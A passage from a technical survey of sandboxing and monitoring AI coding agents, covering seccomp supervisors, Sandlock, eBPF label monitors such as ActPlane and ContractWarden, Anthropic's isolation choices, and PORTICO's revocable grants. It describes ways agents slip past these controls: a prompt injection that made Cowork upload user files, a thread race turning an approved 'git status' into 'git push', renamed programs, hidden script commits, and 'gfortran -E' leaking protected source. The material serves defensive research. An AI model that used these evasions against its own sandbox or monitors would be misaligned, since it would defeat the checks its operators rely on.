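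The kernel flaw let a process change the cached copy of a file it had permission only to read. Containers started from the same image share these copies in the host's memory, although no entry in `config.json` allows this. In the OpenShell-only pod, a change made inside the sandbox appeared in a new container on the same machine. With Kata, the exploit failed because the virtual machine did not use the host's cached copies.

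A seccomp filter could have blocked the kernel encryption interface that the exploit used. Red Hat argues that blocking it would break legitimate encryption software, and an operator would also have needed to suspect the interface before anyone published the flaw.

Red Hat, which sells a product based on Kata, chose one attack suited to each layer, so the test doesn't show how often either layer would stop attacks in general. The test also didn't measure the effect on speed. But it does establish that neither layer can replace the other, because a microVM does not restrict the network connections its processes make, and Landlock and seccomp depend on the kernel they share with the agent.

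### How Anthropic chose among the three

Anthropic uses a different boundary for each of its three main agent products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. Claude Code runs on the developer's machine in the Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox. Cowork, a desktop product for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and process table.

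Anthropic based the choice partly on what users can judge. Claude Code can ask developers to approve exceptions because they can usually read a shell command. The sandbox also helps by reducing the number of prompts by 84 percent. Cowork's typical user cannot assess a command, so Anthropic wanted a boundary that did not depend on approvals.

Cowork's harness originally ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside process could grant the agent an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the harness outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, though the arrangement now depends on the harness sending every command to the virtual machine. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to work with other programs on the host. These servers now run like any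 other software the user installs, with the broad authority that AgentBound is meant to remove.

In the failures Anthropic describes, gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software worked, but the parts Anthropic added failed. Cowork's proxy allowed connections to Anthropic's service, which the product needs. A malicious file contained instructions for Claude to upload the user's documents there with an attacker's key, and the proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now accepts only requests that carry a token issued to the session's virtual machine. This token is closer to a capability than the destination check was, because it identifies one session and carries that session's rights.

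The virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that many companies run on employees' computers to watch for suspicious processes. This software could detect Cowork's virtual machine but none of the programs inside. Administrators can retrieve logs of what happened, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

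## Checking a new process at the moment it starts

A seccomp filter can pause an exec call and pass it to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which can read the program's arguments. None of the restrictions described so far checks those arguments at exec, so none can allow `git status` and refuse `git push` for every process in a sandbox. The supervisor also receives the exec calls that a test makes from inside Python, which a harness's command rules miss.

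### How a supervisor answers a system call

Linux calls this mechanism seccomp user notification. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the exchange, which works like this for exec:

1. The child installs a seccomp filter that marks `execve` for notification. The kernel returns a listening descriptor, which the child passes to the supervisor, for example over a local socket.
2. When the child or one of its descendants calls `execve`, the kernel pauses the calling thread before loading anything.
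3. The supervisor reads a notification from the listening descriptor. It contains the call's number, its arguments as plain numbers, the thread's ID and a unique number for this request.
4. Two of those arguments are the memory addresses of the program's path and its argument list. The supervisor reads the text at these addresses through `/proc`.
5. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the request is still pending. If the child has died, its ID may now belong to another process, and the text may have come from that process's memory.
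6. The supervisor replies, and the thread resumes.

The supervisor can reply in three ways. It can deny the call, which gives the child an error. It can perform the operation itself and send the child the result. Or it can tell the kernel to run the call normally.

By performing an operation for the child, the supervisor can grant it something close to a capability. If the child asks to open a file, the supervisor can open it and have the kernel add the descriptor to the child's file descriptor table. The child then holds a reference to that file but gains no right to open others by name.

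This doesn't work for exec, because exec replaces the program in the process that calls it, and the supervisor is a different process. The supervisor can only deny an exec or let it continue.

If the supervisor crashes, marked calls fail with the error "Function not implemented". The agent then cannot start new programs, which is safer than being able to start any program.

### Connecting a container to a supervisor

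The OCI specification lets an operator request notifications in a container's `config.json`. For the Python agent, the filter could include these settings:

```
"seccomp": {
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
  "listenerPath": "/run/exec-supervisor.sock",
  "listenerMetadata": "agent-a",
  "syscalls": [ { "names": ["execve", "execveat"],
                  "action": "SCMP_ACT_NOTIFY" } ]
}
```

The runtime sends the listening descriptor to the socket at `listenerPath`, along with the container's ID, its process number and the metadata string. One supervisor can therefore serve many containers and apply different rules to each. If the runtime cannot deliver the descriptor, it must report an error. *seccomp listener* (2022) explains that the runtime takes no part in the decisions after the handover. Kinvolk's *Bringing Seccomp Notify to Runc and Kubernetes* (2022) lists runc 1.1.0 as the first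 version to support this.

With this configuration, the supervisor's first notification would be for runc's own exec call, which loads `bash`. If the supervisor denied that call, the container would not start.

### A race between two threads

When the supervisor replies "continue", the kernel reads the path and arguments from the child's memory again. Another thread in the same process can change them in the meantime:

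| Moment | Calling thread | Other thread | Supervisor and kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts `git status` in memory and calls `execve` | Waits | The kernel pauses the calling thread |
| 2 | Paused | Waits | The supervisor reads `git status` and decides to allow it |
| 3 | Paused | Overwrites `status` with `push` | |
| 4 | Paused | | The supervisor replies "continue" |
| 5 | Becomes `git push` | Ends, because exec keeps only one thread | The kernel reads the arguments again and loads `git` |

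This is a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, because the supervisor approved one command and the kernel ran another. An agent's honest mistake won't trigger it, but a few lines of code in a hostile package or a test file can.

The Linux manual page warns that notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would still block it if someone changed its arguments. The manual says notification is meant to let a privileged supervisor do things for a container that the container may not do itself, such as mounting a disk.

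A supervisor can avoid the race in two ways. It can refuse a call regardless of its arguments, or it can copy the arguments once, check the copy and perform the operation from that copy. The second method works for network connections, but neither is enough for exec rules that depend on the arguments.

### How Sandlock divides the decisions

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source sandbox for agents' commands. Any Linux user can run the sandbox without administrator rights. Its main design rule is to make each decision at the earliest point where it can be made reliably. The kernel enforces decisions that can be made before the program starts, and the supervisor handles only those that depend on the details of a call.

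| Where | What it decides |
|---|---|
| Landlock | Readable and writable directories, TCP ports, signals and some local sockets |
| seccomp filter | System calls that Sandlock always refuses |
| Supervisor | Connections to particular hosts, program arguments, numbers of processes, memory use, and file changes that Sandlock holds back until the command ends |

To enforce rules about web requests, the supervisor redirects the connection to a local proxy, which checks the method, host and path. The proxy can do this for encrypted traffic only if the program trusts a certificate made for the sandbox.

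If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule without a race, Sandlock denies the operation. By default, it also will not run if the kernel lacks the Landlock features it needs, whereas Salaün advises skipping missing restrictions. Version 0.8.6 (2026) lets the caller waive individual protections on older kernels.

The child applies the restrictions to itself after `fork`. It sets `no_new_privs`, applies the Landlock rules, installs the filter and sends the listening descriptor to its parent, which acts as the supervisor. It then waits until the supervisor is ready, closes all inherited descriptors except standard input, output and error, and calls `exec`, so no untrusted code runs before the supervisor is listening.

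Wang and Zheng write that the file policy grants "read and write capabilities over host paths". As with nono's `CapabilitySet`, these capabilities are entries in an access list, not references to files.

### Freezing the sandbox

An application that uses Sandlock, such as a harness, can supply a `policy_fn` function. Sandlock calls this function when a sandboxed process makes certain system calls, and for exec it also passes the program's arguments. The function can allow the call, deny it, allow it and flag it, or change the sandbox's permissions.

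To prevent the race, Sandlock stops every thread that could rewrite the arguments. Other threads in the calling process can do so, and so can other processes that share memory with it. According to comments in the source code of Sandlock, the supervisor proceeds as follows:

1. It traces every call that creates a process and records the child before the child runs any code, so its list of processes is complete.
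2. When a process calls exec, the supervisor lists all the threads of all the processes in the sandbox. It stops every one except the caller, using `ptrace`, the debugging call.
3. It reads the arguments and passes them to `policy_fn`.
4. If the function allows the call, the supervisor tells the kernel to continue. The kernel rereads the same arguments and ends the caller's other threads as part of exec. The supervisor then releases the other processes.
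5. If the function denies the call, the supervisor releases everything it stopped.

If the supervisor cannot stop one of the threads, it refuses the exec. This could happen because a debugger is already attached to a process, so an agent debugging a failing test may be unable to start other programs. Some machines also forbid `ptrace` by policy, and a sandbox with `policy_fn` active could not start any programs on them.

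The supervisor makes an exception for threads in uninterruptible sleep, which it skips on the grounds that a sleeping thread cannot change memory. It does this because of `vfork`, a faster variant of `fork` that puts the parent to sleep until the child calls exec. The supervisor cannot stop the parent during this sleep, and waiting for it would block both the supervisor and the parent forever. Skipping the parent is safe because it stays asleep until exec. But a thread waiting for a disk is in the same state, and it could wake up and change the arguments before the kernel rereads them. Version 0.8.2 appears to leave this gap open.

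Wang is also trying to remove the race from Linux itself. Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp* proposed on 3 May that the kernel keep a copy of the arguments for the supervisor to check, then use that copy when the call continues. According to the proposal, unprivileged supervisors cannot use `ptrace`, so Sandlock had to run with extra privileges or accept the race. The source code shows a narrower restriction, because Ubuntu and Debian by default let a process trace its own descendants, and every process in the sandbox descends from the supervisor.

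Brauner (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 1/3] seccomp*, rejected the proposal the next day as "not acceptable at all" in response to the code it added to how the kernel handles file names. In the seventh version, which Wang (2026), in *[PATCH v7 0/8] seccomp*, posted on 24 July, the supervisor instead puts the approved arguments in a block of memory that the child can read but not change, and the kernel takes them from there.

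In a June exchange quoted by Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH v3 2/3] seccomp*, Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, raised a broader objection, saying he preferred not to make notification a security boundary at all because "there are so many corner cases". Wang replied that Sandlock needed the change and called its current use of `ptrace` "ugly" and slow.

### Counting processes

Sandlock also sends the supervisor calls that create processes, and the supervisor counts the sandbox's processes but not its threads. Once the sandbox reaches its limit, the next `fork` fails with `EAGAIN`, meaning the program can try again later. The limit applies to processes running at the same time, so a test suite can start thousands of short-lived helpers one after another.

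The supervisor limits memory in a similar way, by adding up the address space that processes request. Programs often request more than they use, so the total can reach the limit while plenty of physical memory remains. The supervisor also doesn't count some growth, such as that of the main thread's stack. Wang and Zheng consider these limits adequate for buggy code, but they recommend cgroups against an attacker who is trying to exhaust the machine. The kernel enforces cgroup limits as it allocates resources.

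### Pipelines with different permissions

In a shell pipeline such as `cat data.csv | tr a-z A-Z`, both programs normally have the shell's permissions. Sandlock can run each program in its own sandbox and connect the two with an ordinary kernel pipe. Watson and colleagues suggested much the same arrangement for Capsicum in 2010.

In Wang and Zheng's example, `cat` is allowed to read a private directory, but `tr`, which converts the text to capitals, is not. An attacker who took over `tr` could still read whatever `cat` sent it, but could not open other files in the directory. The same method can separate a stage that reads untrusted web pages from one that has network access.

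Sandlock doesn't check what passes through the pipe, which matters when the receiving stage runs code. Sandlock's README gives an example in which one stage writes a shell command and the next passes it to `sh`, which can read private data but has no network access. An attacker who controls the first stage can choose any command for the second. The data still can't leave through the network, but the command's output returns to the harness and may reach the model.

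Whoever writes the pipeline must also divide the work sensibly. Sandlock enforces each stage's permissions but cannot determine whether the stage needs them.

### What Wang and Zheng measured

Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, and each gave the expected result:

| What they tried | Results |
|---|---|
| Reading outside and inside the permitted directories | Denied, allowed |
| Writing outside and inside the permitted directories | Denied, allowed |
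| Connecting to a host off and on the list | Refused, allowed |
| Reading a private directory from a stage without permission and from one with it | Denied, allowed |
| Creating more processes than a limit of four | Failed with `EAGAIN` |
| Allocating more memory than a limit of 64 MB | Blocked |

These checks show that the ordinary rules work when a program makes an ordinary request. None of them tests exec arguments, and nobody in the study tried to break out of the sandbox. Sandlock's source code includes a test of whether the supervisor stops another process before an exec, but the test includes no attempt to change the arguments.

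Studies in this field often lack adversarial testing. In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviewed 39 papers and found no isolation study that retested its own defence against the kinds of bypass that defeat real command lists.

The speed tests ran on a single machine with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18:

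| Test | Without Sandlock | With Sandlock |
|---|---|---|
| Starting `/bin/echo` | | About 5 ms longer |
| Creating 1,000 worker processes | | About 530 ms, or 1,900 forks per second |
| Median network round trip for a 256-byte message, through the supervisor | 20 microseconds | 55 microseconds |
| Redis database, write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 |

Sandlock took about 5 ms to start `/bin/echo`, and Docker took about 44 times as long. A harness can therefore run every shell command in a new Sandlock sandbox without a noticeable delay. The supervisor adds 35 microseconds to each network message, which is negligible for calls to a language model because they take at least a tenth of a second. If a rule names only TCP ports, Landlock enforces it and the supervisor adds no delay.

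The fork rate does not include any exec calls, because the workers were copies of a process that had already loaded its code. Tracing, which `policy_fn` requires, took most of the time, and the rate was about 30 percent higher without `policy_fn`. Wang and Zheng give no figure for stopping a whole sandbox at each exec. A large build may start thousands of compiler processes, many of them at once, and each exec would briefly stop all the others. Redis is a poor guide to that slowdown because it is one long-running program.

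Wang and Zheng also ran `python3`, `make`, `node` and `pytest` unmodified, after granting each program access to its temporary directories. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws. They recommend a microVM when hostile users share a machine.

### From installing packages to running tests

Suppose the Python agent enters `pip install -r requirements.txt && pytest tests/` in a running shell. Installation needs the package registry and the cache, and the tests need neither. The harness could supply this function:

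```
def on_event(event, ctx):
    if event.syscall == "execve" and event.argv_contains("pytest"):
        ctx.restrict_network([])    # no new connections
        ctx.deny_path("/cache")     # no package cache
    return 0                        # allow the call
```

`pip` starts, connects to the registry and fills the cache. When the shell calls exec for `pytest`, the supervisor stops the sandbox and runs the function, which withdraws both permissions before any test code runs. The network restriction is permanent, so hostile code in a test cannot undo it.

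The function relies on arguments that the agent chooses. If the agent puts the tests in `run.py` and imports `pytest` there, `pytest` never appears in the arguments and the tests keep their network access. The program's name in the argument list is also only a convention, so the caller can start `curl` and give its name as `python`. Sandlock doesn't pass the function the path of the program file, so the function can't check the name against it.

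For this reason, Wang and Zheng treat arguments as a signal for tightening other permissions, not as a containment boundary. If the signal fails here, the tests can still reach only the registry and the files that the sandbox allowed from the start. The paper's example only flags a command that mentions `curl`, with a comment that an agent can evade the match. The README's version denies the command, which gives less protection than it seems to. Rashidi describes ShellSieve, a tool that searched for ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. It found that between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

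This function can also raise false alarms. `pip install pytest` contains the word, so the function would cut off the network just before the download. It would also cut off any installation still running in the background, because the restriction covers the whole sandbox. Sandlock has a separate call for restricting one process.

A harness can avoid guessing by running installation and tests as separate commands, each in its own sandbox with fixed permissions. Sandlock exposes the GPU only on request, so the harness could request it for the test sandbox and not for the installation sandbox. A Landlock-restricted shell can't make that distinction for its children. The harness still has to decide which permissions each command gets. If the agent puts both steps on one line, the harness must split the line, refuse it or fall back on a function like the one above.

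## Rules that depend on which process started which

Many projects tell their coding agents to run the tests before committing. Whether a `git commit` is acceptable then depends on whether the tests ran, whether they passed, and whether anyone has edited the code since. Sandlock's supervisor checks the arguments of the exec call, which contain none of this history. A monitor inside the kernel can keep track of it. The monitor attaches labels to processes and files, passes the labels on as processes start one another and exchange data, and checks each new operation against them.

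### Hooks that refuse and hooks that only observe

These monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets a privileged user load small programs into the running kernel. Each program runs whenever the kernel reaches a chosen point, called a hook. Before loading a program, the kernel checks that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. Unlike seccomp filters, eBPF programs can keep data between runs, storing it in kernel tables called maps that several programs can share.

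*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) explains that the type of hook determines whether an eBPF program can block an operation. Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks run just before a sensitive operation, and AppArmor, SELinux and Landlock also make their decisions at these hooks. An eBPF program at an LSM hook blocks the operation by returning an error. An example program in the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs* (2020) returns "operation not permitted" when a process tries to change the protection of its own heap memory.

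Tracepoints run after an event, and kprobes attach to kernel functions for debugging. A program at either can record the event but cannot refuse the operation, although some monitors kill the process afterwards. Galletta's tool rejects any policy that would use an observe-only hook to deny an operation.

An LSM hook also avoids the race that affects seccomp supervisors, because the BPF program attached to it examines the same arguments that the kernel will use. But an ordinary user can't load such a program, and the kernel's BPF security module must be enabled. ActPlane, the monitor described below, includes a function that checks whether the module is enabled.

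### How labels spread

A label is a mark that the monitor keeps for a process, a file or a connection. The usual rules are simple:

| Event | Effect on labels |
|---|---|
| fork | The child gets its parent's labels |
| exec | The process keeps its labels |
| Write | The file gains the process's labels |
| Read | The process gains the file's labels |

ActPlane stores each object's labels as 64 bits, so merging two sets takes one OR operation. If a process with labels 0001 reads a file with labels 0100, the process then has 0101, and these rules never remove a label.

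Landlock and seccomp restrictions pass only from parent to child, but a label on a file can reach an unrelated process. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that wrote a malicious script and an entry telling cron, the system's scheduler, to run it every hour. Cron is not a descendant of the agent. When cron ran the script, the script opened a connection that would give an attacker a shell. The script file still carried its label, so AgentLoupe could trace the connection back to the model exchange that produced the script. AgentLoupe only records events, and it added at most 8 percent to the running time of three test tasks. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often its labels spread too far or miss a link.

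The main weakness of the method is that labels spread too far. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*. Their monitor, Argus, labels any process that reads a credential. The label spreads to the agent through the pipe that returns tool output, so after one command reads a credential, the agent and every command it starts are labeled for the rest of the session.

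### A commit rule in ActPlane

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, turn labels into rules that the kernel enforces. A rule has up to five parts:

- a source, such as a program, file or network address, which gives a label to whatever matches it
- a target operation, such as running a program or writing to a path
- an effect: `notify` sends the agent a message, `block` refuses the operation beforehand, and `kill` ends the process afterwards
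- an optional gate, which is a condition about ancestry or earlier events
- a reason, which goes back to the agent when the rule matches

One of their examples, adapted here for the Python project, is:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule commit-needs-tests:
  kill exec "git" "commit" if AGENT
  unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run pytest first, then commit."
```

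The gate opens when `pytest` exits with status 0 and closes again when anyone writes to a Python file. Suppose the agent puts the commit in a script:

| What happens | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| The harness, `claude`, starts | Gives the process the AGENT label |
| The agent edits `parser.py` | Closes the gate |
| The agent writes `release.sh`, which contains `git commit` | Labels the file AGENT |
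| The agent runs `bash release.sh` | Gives the new shell AGENT; no rule matches |
| The script's shell starts `git commit` | Finds AGENT and a closed gate, kills the process and reports the reason |
| The agent runs `pytest`, which passes | Opens the gate |
| The agent runs `release.sh` again | Lets the commit proceed |

A command rule in the harness could have matched only `bash release.sh`. The example uses `kill`, which takes effect after the operation. Here the operation is only loading `git`, so this should stop `git` before it creates a commit. With a deletion or a network message, `kill` may come too late. The README in a fork of ActPlane has a version of the rule that uses `block` instead. According to that README, without BPF at the LSM hooks, rules can only notify or kill.

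The rule still identifies programs by name. `pytest --version` also exits with 0, so it would satisfy the rule without running a test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a custom Git client would avoid a rule about `git`, although the client's file and network operations would remain visible.

### Adding rules without removing any

ActPlane lets an agent write rules for itself and for agents it starts. It groups processes into policy domains, which form a tree. The rules for a domain *D* are

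policy(*D*) = policy(parent(*D*)) + local(*D*)

so a child domain has all its parent's rules plus its own. An agent could start a helper to write documentation and add a rule that the helper may write only in `docs/`. Neither could remove the commit rule if the operator had loaded it first. A checker in the kernel rejects any change that weakens an inherited rule, including a new label designed to satisfy an inherited rule's `unless`. The effect resembles Landlock's layers, but the rules can also refer to earlier events.

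A rule is inherited if it was loaded before the agent started, whether a person or another model wrote it. The agent cannot change or remove inherited rules. Rules that the agent adds later help a cooperative agent that makes mistakes, but an attacker who controls the agent could leave them out or make them useless.

Zheng and colleagues suggest dealing with labels that have spread too far by starting a fresh subprocess, which they say clears inherited labels. But the commit rule works only because subprocesses inherit labels, and their paper doesn't explain which subprocesses start without them.

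### What 64 projects ask of their agents

Zheng and colleagues wanted to know how many of the instructions that projects give their agents could be enforced by a kernel monitor. They collected instruction files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` from 64 popular repositories and divided them into 2,116 statements. A language model labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Of the statements, 1,361 (about 64 percent) were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set conditions on an action. The rest were descriptions.

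| What it takes to check the policy | Share of the 1,361 policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the agent's reasoning or wording | 17% | Explain changes before making them |
| Reading file contents | 38% | Use `const` rather than `let` |
| One operation | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Memory of earlier operations | 16% | Run the tests before committing |

The last three rows make up the 83 percent that Zheng and colleagues call observable by the system. ActPlane covers only the last two, or 45 percent, because it does not inspect file contents. Although 16 percent of the rules need memory, 81 percent of the repositories had at least one such rule.

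Only 26.4 percent of the observable policies named every command and path involved, so most need further information before they can become rules. For example, someone has to find out what "the test suite" means in a given repository, and the agent usually knows. Codex, running GPT-5.5, translated all 607 policies in the last two rows into rules that compiled, at about three cents each. A rule that compiles may still be too broad or too narrow, and this affected the tests that followed.

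### Compliance, safety and speed

For the compliance test, Zheng and colleagues took 38 of the 607 policies and had a model write five sequences of agent actions for each. Two obeyed the policy, and three broke it directly, through a script, or inside a file that looked harmless. They replayed each sequence under several systems and then let an agent continue. A language model judged the outcomes, counting a violation as resolved only if the system intervened and the agent then tried to comply.

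| System | Correct outcomes | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant sequences left alone, of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model that checks each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks labels between tool calls | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without reasons | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

The first three systems caught almost none of the violations hidden in files, because they check tool calls and the forbidden operation happened in a subprocess. ActPlane and its version without reasons both detected about three quarters of the violations, but ActPlane did better because an agent that received only a generic error rarely worked out what to do instead. For an operator who just wants to detect or stop the operation, the difference between the two versions is therefore much smaller than the table shows.

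ActPlane wrongly intervened in 18 compliant sequences, in 17 of them because the translated rule was too broad. When the model revised the rules that had missed violations, detection rose from 77.2 to 94.7 percent. But the model used evidence from the missed sequences to revise the rules, and the researchers then tested the revised rules on the same sequences. On 21 complete coding tasks, a more realistic setting, ActPlane raised the compliance score by only 2.8 points over no enforcement.

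The safety test used 361 workplace tasks that ask an agent for something harmful, such as leaking credentials or wiping a system's configuration. Codex read each task description and wrote rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did the harmful thing in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74 percent. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, harmful file contents, or changes inside a separate service that ActPlane's hooks did not cover. The rules also fired in 16 percent of the tasks that had been safe without ActPlane. Because the requests described the harm, the test gives little evidence of how ActPlane handles harmful instructions that an agent first reads partway through a task, in a web page or README.

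With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9 percent overhead to a replay of agent commands and 6.5 percent to a build of the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4 percent. Individual operations slowed down more, with opening a file taking 13.4 microseconds under 100 rules instead of the normal 0.58, but agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. No rule fired during any of these measurements.

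### ContractWarden and Agent-Warden

Two systems from September 2026 use labels for narrower purposes. ContractWarden blocks operations, and Agent-Warden only records them.

*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has a person choose one of three settings for each listed file or directory before a task begins. `allow` adds no restriction and `deny` refuses access. With `no_egress`, a process may read the file but can't use the network afterwards. A model can suggest the settings, but the person decides.

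The `no_egress` restriction passes to child processes and through files, pipes and local sockets, so an agent cannot read a secret in one process and send it from another. ContractWarden checks for the restriction when a process creates a socket, when it connects the socket and when it sends data. It needs the last check because a process could connect first and read the secret later. A launcher creates the process and holds it so that the agent's code cannot run before the restrictions apply. The launcher passes the process's pidfd to a trusted service and releases the process only after the service has installed the settings and read them back.

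*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same four events as the table above and adds a fifth, a child's exit, which passes the child's label to its parent. This keeps a trace intact when a short-lived process does the work, but it also creates some false links. ContractWarden omits this rule because a false link there could cut a harmless parent off from the network.

| | ContractWarden | Agent-Warden |
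|---|---|---|
| Response | Refuses file and network operations | Records a graph of processes and files |
| Functional tests | 19 properties, 30 runs each, all 570 passed | One scenario, 30 runs for each of two versions on two machines, all passed |
| Overhead | 11.96–12.89% in a virtual machine, 35.79–61.54% on a physical one | 0.2–3.5% |
| Workload | Programs that mostly open and read files | Repeated process starts and file operations |
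| Gaps | Files not on the list, some types of communication between processes | io_uring, memory-mapped files, labels lost after a reboot or when memory runs short |

The overheads come from different workloads, so they cannot be used to rank the two systems. On ContractWarden's file tests, ActPlane added 33 to 61 percent overhead in the virtual machine and 137 to 179 percent on the physical one, far more than on ActPlane's own, more varied workloads. ActPlane also fully passed only 9 of the 19 properties, but the properties came from ContractWarden's threat model, and ActPlane had one attempt at each.

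None of ContractWarden's tests used a realistic agent, and its rules could cause problems for one. If a command reads a `no_egress` file and the harness reads the command's output through a pipe, the harness acquires the restriction too and could no longer contact a model on another machine. ContractWarden cannot lift the restriction during a task.

Kashyap and colleagues object that ActPlane and ContractWarden need someone to write the allowed actions in advance, which is hard for an open-ended task. Argus instead derives permissions from the user's request. When no permission covers an operation that could affect anything outside the agent's project, Argus pauses the process at an LSM hook while a separate service, sometimes with the help of a language model, decides whether to allow the operation. Argus stopped 61.1 to 100 percent of attacks, depending on the model driving the agent. But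 it lets process creation and most file reads go ahead immediately, so it does not control which programs an agent may start.

### The compiler may read the file, but the agent may not

Inherited labels work badly when a child process should have access that its parent lacks. In Roy's fluid flow simulator, for example, the compiler has to read the protected source files, but the agent must not. The obvious ActPlane rule blocks any process with the AGENT label from reading those files. But the agent starts the build, so the compiler inherits the label and the build fails.

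Exempting the compiler fixes the build but defeats the rule, because the agent can run `gfortran -E` on a protected file to print the source instead of compiling it. This makes the compiler a confused deputy. Banning `-E` would start another list of forbidden forms, with the same weakness as Roy's list of command names.

Labelling the protected files instead of the agent does not help either. The compiler would pick up the label when it read the files and pass it to the compiled program, which the agent has to run. Somebody would have to tell the monitor when to remove the label. ActPlane's language can name a program that removes labels, but `gfortran` has the same name whether it compiles a file or prints it, so naming it would remove the label in both cases.

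Roy sets out what a check would need in order to enforce the rule:

- It takes place when a process opens the file, since a command names a program and only the open call names the file.
- The permission does not pass to programs that the compiler starts.
- The agent cannot gain the permission by starting the compiler itself. Roy found no system with this property.
- It limits what the compiler can give back to the agent.

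The fourth requirement covers more than file access. Even a normal error message may quote a line of protected source, and the compiled program contains the model's numerical constants. Roy accepts both disclosures because the agent needs the messages to correct its edits and the build is meant to produce the program.

Type enforcement, the scheme behind SELinux's domains and types, meets part of this list. Boebert and Kain described it in 1985, and it refuses any access that the policy does not explicitly allow. A policy could let the compiler's domain read the protected type and give the agent's domain no access to it, so the build would work and `cat` would fail. But the agent could still start the compiler with `-E` and read the output. The policy could stop the compiler from writing to the agent's pipe, but that would also block the error messages. As an ordinary user, Roy could not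 load such a policy anyway.

The other answer is a separate build service, which needs no special kernel policy. A second user account owns the protected files, which are outside the file system the agent can see. The agent sends the service only the identifier of a version of its code. The service builds that version with instructions the agent cannot edit and returns a filtered result. The agent therefore has the right to request a build, but not to read the protected files or run the compiler on them.

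Most of the protection then depends on the filter. Full error messages may contain protected lines, but the agent cannot find its mistakes if the service returns only "passed" or "failed". The agent also writes some of the code being compiled, and it could use a directive such as the GNU assembler's `.incbin` to copy a whole protected file into the finished program. The service should therefore compile the agent's files without access to the protected ones and link the results afterwards.

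A person also has to maintain the build instructions, a job the agent might otherwise have done. Roy recommends the service where the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. Where those files are still being developed, the service takes away the cycle of editing, building and fixing that made the agent useful. Roy has kept the original arrangement and warns others with a similar one to assume that protected content can leave through the build's output.

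## Granting permissions for part of a task and taking them back

A permission can be necessary for one step of a task and dangerous for the rest. The Python agent needs the network while `pip` installs packages. If that permission lasts until the whole task ends, a hostile test can use it an hour later to send out the source code. The agent can also send out the code if it reads a bug report with injected instructions after the installation.

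*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines its title phrase as a temporary permission that stays available after the reason for it has gone. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, measured a cruder form of the problem in OpenClaw, which offered every session at least 15 tools, although an agent summarising a document used only one. Their system, AgentWarden, cuts the list to four before such a session starts, but it chooses only once per session, so a tool needed only for the first step stays available for all the later ones.

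### How PORTICO grants and closes a permission

PORTICO, Santos-Grueiro's system, is a monitor between the model and its tools. Before a task starts, someone writes a contract. It lists the permissions the model has from the beginning, those it may request later, the events that end each later permission, and the things that are always forbidden. A temporary permission then goes through four steps:

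1. **Request.** The model names a resource and an effect, such as writing to a particular file. The request does not touch the file.
2. **Grant.** If a rule in the contract covers the request, the monitor creates handles for that resource and effect and offers them to the model on its next turn.
3. **Use.** The model calls a tool with a handle, and the monitor checks that the grant is still open.
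4. **Closure.** When a trusted event ends the grant, the monitor stops offering the handles and rejects any later call that uses one.

Trusted events include a passing result from tests that the monitor started, the end of a phase of work, and a person's decision to revoke. The grants do not change if the model only writes that it has finished a subgoal. The model also cannot reopen a closed grant by asking again, because a new grant needs a new trusted event.

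A PORTICO handle is close to a capability in the 1966 sense. It can also be revoked, unlike most of the Linux mechanisms measured against the five tests for a grant. The monitor keeps the record that each handle refers to, so closing the grant disables every copy of the handle.

### The descriptor and the set of executable capabilities

PORTICO translates each proposed operation into a descriptor:

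*β* = (*u*, *p*, *r*, *e*, *ι*, *φ*)

One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is an agent that has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. To read one of the program's files, it needs this descriptor:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *u* | Tool | `read_file` |
| *p* | Privilege | read |
| *r* | Resource | `src/serialization.py` |
| *e* | Type of side effect | inspect code |
| *ι* | Purpose within the task | propagate the timeout |
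| *φ* | Phase of work | patch |

The phase comes from the monitor's own records. The model can state a purpose, but its statement alone never justifies a grant.

A capability is a pair *α* = (*β*, *κ*), where *κ* records where the permission came from. The permission either existed at the start of the task or came from a particular grant, in which case *κ* includes the grant's handle and its epoch, a marker for one period of validity. Two grants for the same operation therefore produce different capabilities, and an old handle stays invalid even if the monitor later permits that operation again.

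At turn *t*, the model can use the set

*V*ₜ = {*α* ∈ Capₜ : *J*(*α*, *s*ₜ)}

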